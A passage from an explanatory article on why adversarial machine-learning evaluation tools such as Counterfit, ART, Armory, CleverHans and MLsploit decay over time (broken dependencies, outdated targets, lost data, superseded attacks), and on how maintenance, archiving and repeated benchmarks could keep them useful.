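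The dispute hardly matters to users, because Two Six had already put a clear notice on the old repository. According to the copy on Ecosyste.ms, the old version is only for GARD participants, and everyone else should use armory-library. MLsploit's users have no such guidance.

### Four kinds of decay

#### The software no longer installs or runs

Research code usually relies on dozens of packages written by other people, who change them without knowing who depends on them. Armory's last two releases show how a small change can stop an experiment. The developers of NumPy, the standard Python package for numerical work, removed the name "np.object", which had referred to a general type of data, and programs that still used it crashed.

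Two Six fixed this problem in two places in Armory and released version 0.19.1. Poisoning experiments still failed for the same reason, so it released another fix, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of armory-testbed*. These were small fixes for people who knew the code. Users of an unmaintained tool would have to find and fix each such fault themselves.

Maintenance can also break old experiments. ART 1.20.0 added support for recent versions of the YOLO object detector and removed support for TensorFlow 1 and MXNet, two older systems for building neural networks. It also removed the attacks that existed only for those systems, as the release notes in NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0* show. TensorFlow 1 was the current version when ShapeShifter and SHIELD came out, so anyone repeating an experiment from that period may need an old version of ART.

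CleverHans went through a similar change when version 4.0.0 dropped TensorFlow 1 and Python 2. Wenink, writing on a personal website five days after the release, thought the developers had not yet moved everything over from version 3.1.0. The defences folder was mostly empty. Such an early account is weak evidence of what the library contained later.

#### The target no longer resembles real products

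An evaluation tool can keep working after the classifiers it attacks have become outdated. MalwareGym and secml-malware mostly attack classifiers from 2018 or earlier. These classifiers are still useful for comparing two attacks, but results on them are poor evidence about an antivirus product in 2026.

Counterfit's example targets include classifiers of handwritten digits, satellite images and film reviews, as well as a credit-fraud model. None was ever close to a security product. They are meant for learning the program, and companies are expected to connect their own models. Such targets become outdated slowly because nobody relies on their results.

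Updating a target model is separate work from repairing software. Somebody has to collect new malware or traffic, check the labels and train a new model. Researchers can use ART to attack newer YOLO models, but they still have to run the tests.

#### Data and hosted services disappear

Some experiments depend on external servers and services that can't be stored in a code repository. A third of the malicious PDFs collected for Barnum no longer worked, some because the server they contacted had gone offline. AVPASS depended on VirusTotal, where the antivirus engines began to recognise its blank test app during the experiment. Repeating the queries now would test different engines, so the 2017 result can't be reproduced exactly even if the code runs.

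Smaller dependencies cause the same problem. Counterfit's text attacks need a list of common English words, which the user downloads during installation. If the list's host moved it, the attacks might fail even though Counterfit's code had not changed.

#### Stronger attacks replace the old ones

The last kind of decay happens when researchers find better attacks than the ones in the tool. It causes no error message, because the tool still installs, the target is current and the data is available. But the results then show only that a model resists attacks that a competent attacker would no longer use.

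Counterfit's text attacks show how an evaluation tool can become outdated. Most of their names include the year of the paper that introduced them, and the newest is from 2021. Some may still be strong, but a model that withstands all of them has not been tested against any attack devised in the following five years.

### Counterfit and the libraries beneath it

Microsoft describes Counterfit as an automation layer for other frameworks, including ART and TextAttack, a library for attacking language models and other text classifiers. Counterfit has no attacks of its own. When a user chooses an attack on an image classifier, Counterfit passes the image and settings to ART, which calculates the changes to the image using NumPy and other packages. Those packages need a suitable version of Python.

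The instructions in Microsoft's *Counterfit* list 19 attacks on text and 19 on images, plus 31 ordinary image changes such as blurring and rotation. According to HiddenLayer, such changes come from AugLy, a Meta library that Counterfit uses to test for common corruptions. Reusing other projects' code gave Microsoft's team a broad tool with fairly little code of its own, but the tool's quality depends on at least three of those projects, each with its own schedule.

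If a tool that depends on ART is set to install the latest version, it receives ART's bug fixes automatically but may crash when ART's developers rename a function or remove an attack. If it instead requires the version that worked on the day of release, it keeps working for longer but misses every later fix. An active team can use the second method safely by testing and adopting new versions from time to time, but without such a team both methods get worse each year.

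The risk grows with the length of the chain. In a hypothetical case where each of four links independently has a 90% chance of going a year without a breaking change, the chance that all four do is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Over three years it is 0.9¹², or about 28%. A program can therefore stop working even though each of its parts seems reliable.

Counterfit's installation instructions use Python 3.8, and Python's developers stopped issuing security fixes for that version in October 2024. Microsoft says newer versions are acceptable, but that doesn't guarantee that every dependency works with them. Counterfit was still at version 1.1.0 in April 2026.

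ART is unusual in how many other tools depend on it. DARPA (2021) presented Armory as the centre of the tools produced under GARD and noted that it uses ART. armory-library also uses ART. An error in one of ART's attacks could therefore affect results from Counterfit, Armory and armory-library at once. Passing tests in two of these tools isn't independent confirmation if both ran the same code.

### What containers preserve

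MLsploit's containers protect its modules from software updates elsewhere on the computer, but only if someone has saved the finished containers, called images. Many repositories hold only the instructions for building an image, which may produce a different result years later.

A container recipe in the CleverHans repository starts from Ubuntu 14.04, a 2014 version of Linux, and then downloads other packages. A recipe can specify the exact copy of each item it needs by its hash. According to the Scorecard data from Ecosyste.ms, none of the repository's three container recipes specified its starting image this way, and only 4 of the repository's 52 commands for installing Python packages used hashes. Anyone who builds the container now may get different versions from those its developers tested, or find that a download no longer exists.

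A saved image avoids this problem but also preserves every security flaw in the old software. The same Scorecard check found 447 known vulnerabilities in CleverHans. Most such flaws are in packages that a project depends on rather than in its own code. Many of the identifiers date from 2021, and the repository still contains the old 3.1.0 version. The check counts known flaws without testing whether an attacker could reach them, so most may be harmless in normal use.

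The risk from outdated software in a container depends on where the container runs. The risk is small for a researcher who opens it for an afternoon on an isolated computer, but greater for a university that offers it as a web service, as MLsploit's design allows, because other people can then submit files to the outdated software. Containers also share the core of the host's operating system, so they isolate dangerous code less strictly than a virtual machine does, which calls for particular care with a tool whose normal input is malware.

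Old models can also contain malicious code. HiddenLayer points out that files in Pickle, a very common format for saving trained models, can run code as soon as someone loads them. A researcher who downloads an unofficial copy of an old classifier may therefore run an attacker's program before testing anything. Loading the model in a container limits the damage but doesn't remove the code.

A container also leaves out anything outside the software, such as special hardware or a server that has gone offline. It can't update an outdated target or attack, but it lets researchers check exactly what the original experiment did.

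### How an old attack makes a weak model look robust

A successful attack proves that a model has a weakness, but a failed one proves only that this attack failed. A robustness test therefore gives an upper limit. For a set of attacks *A*, the measured robustness is

*R*(*A*) = (inputs that the model detects after every attack in *A*) / (inputs that it detected at first)

Adding an attack to *A* can only lower *R* or leave it unchanged. The model's robustness against the best possible attack is therefore no higher than the measured figure, and may be far lower.

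Suppose a classifier initially detects 1,000 malicious files. One old attack gets 150 of them through and another gets 200 through, with 100 files in common. Together they get 250 files through, so *R* is 75%. A new attack then gets 900 files through, including 230 of those 250. The three attacks together get 920 files through, so *R* falls to 8% even though the classifier has not changed.

*REPLICANT* found real differences nearly as large with the Android detector DRMD. An old tool could also rank two products in the wrong order. If 10% of an outdated attack's files evade product A and 30% evade product B, A looks better. With a stronger attack, 80% might evade A and 40% might evade B, because A's developers had, perhaps unknowingly, protected it only against the older attack.

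An attack can be weak because it is old or because it contains a programming error. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) gives such errors as a reason for building a shared library. It explains that results from separately written attacks are not comparable, since a good result may come from a robust model or from a poor implementation of the attack.

Shared libraries have errors too. Foolbox's developers added an attack called AdamPGD in version 3.3.2. Projected gradient descent (PGD) changes an input in many small steps along the model's gradient, and Adam adjusts the size of each step based on earlier ones. The developers corrected the attack in version 3.3.3 because it had not been using Adam, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of Foolbox Native*.

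A researcher who ran both PGD and AdamPGD in the faulty version of Foolbox may have believed that a model had withstood two different attacks when it had faced much the same attack twice. The mistake caused no crash, so it would have been easy to miss. People who updated Foolbox received the correction, but a container that preserves the earlier version to keep old results reproducible also reproduces their errors.

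A newer attack isn't always stronger, and attacks from different years may find different weaknesses, so it is usually best to keep the old attacks when adding new ones and count an input as safe only if all of them fail. This takes more computing time, and each new attack adds code that somebody has to maintain.

### How often published work can be reproduced

In 2023, Olszewski and colleagues carried out the largest systematic check of this field, examining nearly 750 papers on machine learning in security from leading security conferences between 2013 and 2022, along with their code and data. Many of those conferences had introduced committees to check whether submitted code works. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in the availability of code and data before and after the committees began. But in the three years for which they had results, material that had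 passed a committee's check worked more often than material that had not.

The second result doesn't show that the checks caused the improvement, since researchers with well-organised code are more likely to submit it. The checks happen around the time of publication. Code that passes in 2020 can fail in 2023 for any of the reasons already described, so a certificate on a paper doesn't mean that anyone will maintain the code.

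When Scano and colleagues first ran the code for Pierazzi and colleagues' Android attack, it built almost no apps, but after two repairs it built all of them. Anyone who recorded only the first attempt would have concluded that the attack hardly worked.

Code that still runs may also produce different results from those first reported. GAMMA evaded MalConv much less often in the MAB-Malware paper than in the original GAMMA paper, probably because the malware, the added content or the copy of the classifier differed. The code does not necessarily come with any of these. Reproducing a result requires the exact samples and trained models, which researchers may hesitate to publish because the samples are dangerous or belong to someone else.

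### What could keep these tools useful

#### A foundation as owner

IBM's ART has been part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, since early 2020. The project has mailing lists there for announcements, technical discussion and governance, so decisions about it can be made outside any one company. That should make it easier for others to take over if IBM loses interest.

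ART has the best recent record of the older tools, with two releases in 2025 and about 27,700 downloads in one month of 2026. This is not strong evidence that the foundation made the difference, because IBM had already built a broad library with many users and DARPA's programme also supported it. Download counts also include automated testing systems, which may install the same package repeatedly. In one three-month period, about 37% of downloads were for older versions, so even in a maintained project many users don't receive the latest fixes.

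A prominent host does not ensure that a tool has programmers to maintain it. The CleverHans repository was previously under the names of OpenAI and TensorFlow, both far better known than most university groups, but it still became inactive.

#### Paying people to maintain the tool

According to DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception*, teams from Two Six, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research used the agency's support to contribute a testbed, a toolbox, a dataset and training materials for shared use. Paid developers could quickly fix faults such as the one in NumPy.

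But a programme's funding ends when the programme does. Two Six replaced Armory with armory-library, which was still being updated in July 2025, though only 18 users had starred it, according to Ecosyste.ms. depscope's *armory-library*, an automated rating of the package, lists three downloads a week. Funding kept the tool well maintained for several years but did not create enough users to sustain its successor. A funder that wants a tool to last would have to pay for routine repairs after the research ends, which is harder to justify than a new project because it yields no publications.

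#### Archived copies

Depositing a copy in a permanent archive takes much less work than maintaining a tool. Two Six Labs (2023) placed the source code of armory-library on Zenodo, a research archive run by CERN, as a single 5.4-megabyte file. The record includes a checksum, a short code calculated from the file, so users can confirm that nobody has altered it.

The archived file holds the library but not the packages it requires, so it protects against a deleted repository but not against an incompatible version of NumPy. A better archive for an evaluation tool would also include the finished container, the trained target models and the outputs of the original experiment, which researchers could compare with their own. Live malware can't go in a public archive, but a list of file hashes would let a laboratory with access to a malware collection find the same samples.

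#### Smaller tools

Two Six also described armory-library's interface as "intentionally small and simple". Less code means fewer places for a fault, and a user can replace one part without learning the whole system. MLsploit, by contrast, combines a web page, a data service, a scheduler and eight modules from different areas of security, so a fault in any shared part can stop every experiment.

If eight modules each needed only three days of repairs a year, that would take 24 days, plus any work on the shared parts. That is a lot to ask of students who have moved on to other research. The individual papers and their code may well outlast the platform, because someone who wants to study ShapeShifter doesn't need the Android tools.

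Keeping a library small only partly protects it from decay, because it can decay quickly if it depends on large libraries. Armory-library still has 21 dependencies, according to depscope, so much of its apparent simplicity comes from handing work to other projects.

#### Repeating the tests

Unlike these measures, a benchmark repeated every year or two could address outdated targets and attacks, provided its organisers replace the malware and accept new attacks each time. EMBER2024 updated the data for Windows malware after six years, and in competitions for Android detectors, attackers and defenders have submitted new methods against each other.

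Repeating a benchmark makes results from different years harder to compare, since a detector's score may fall because of harder malware or a better attack. Organisers can separate these causes by running last year's detectors on the new test and this year's detectors on the old one. They would need to keep the old software working, so a periodic benchmark still requires maintenance, but it gives someone a regular reason to do it.

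### Letting a prototype end

A university team may reasonably stop maintaining a prototype once it has answered the research question. MLsploit was built to show that attacks and defences from different fields could share one interface, and to teach students, and it did both. Years of repairs would have taken time from newer work on object detectors without making the original demonstration more convincing.

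This argument is strongest when nobody relies on the tool for current decisions. It is weaker for a library such as ART, which other tools depend on, or for any tool a company uses to decide whether a product is safe. In those cases an outdated result can do harm because it looks like a current one.

A team that stops maintaining a tool can prevent most of the confusion by posting a dated notice. An unofficial copy of Intel Labs' *Modular Adversarial Robustness Toolkit*, another set of tools for testing models, contains a good example. According to the copy, Intel archived the project on 13 July 2026. Intel said it would provide no more fixes or releases and accept no more patches, and suggested that anyone who still needed the software make their own version.

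Such a notice takes minutes to write. For an attack tool, it would ideally also list the last package versions that worked, the date of the newest attack and a stronger alternative. MLsploit's pages have none of this, so a student who finds the platform in 2026 has to work out from conference dates that its attacks are at least seven years old.
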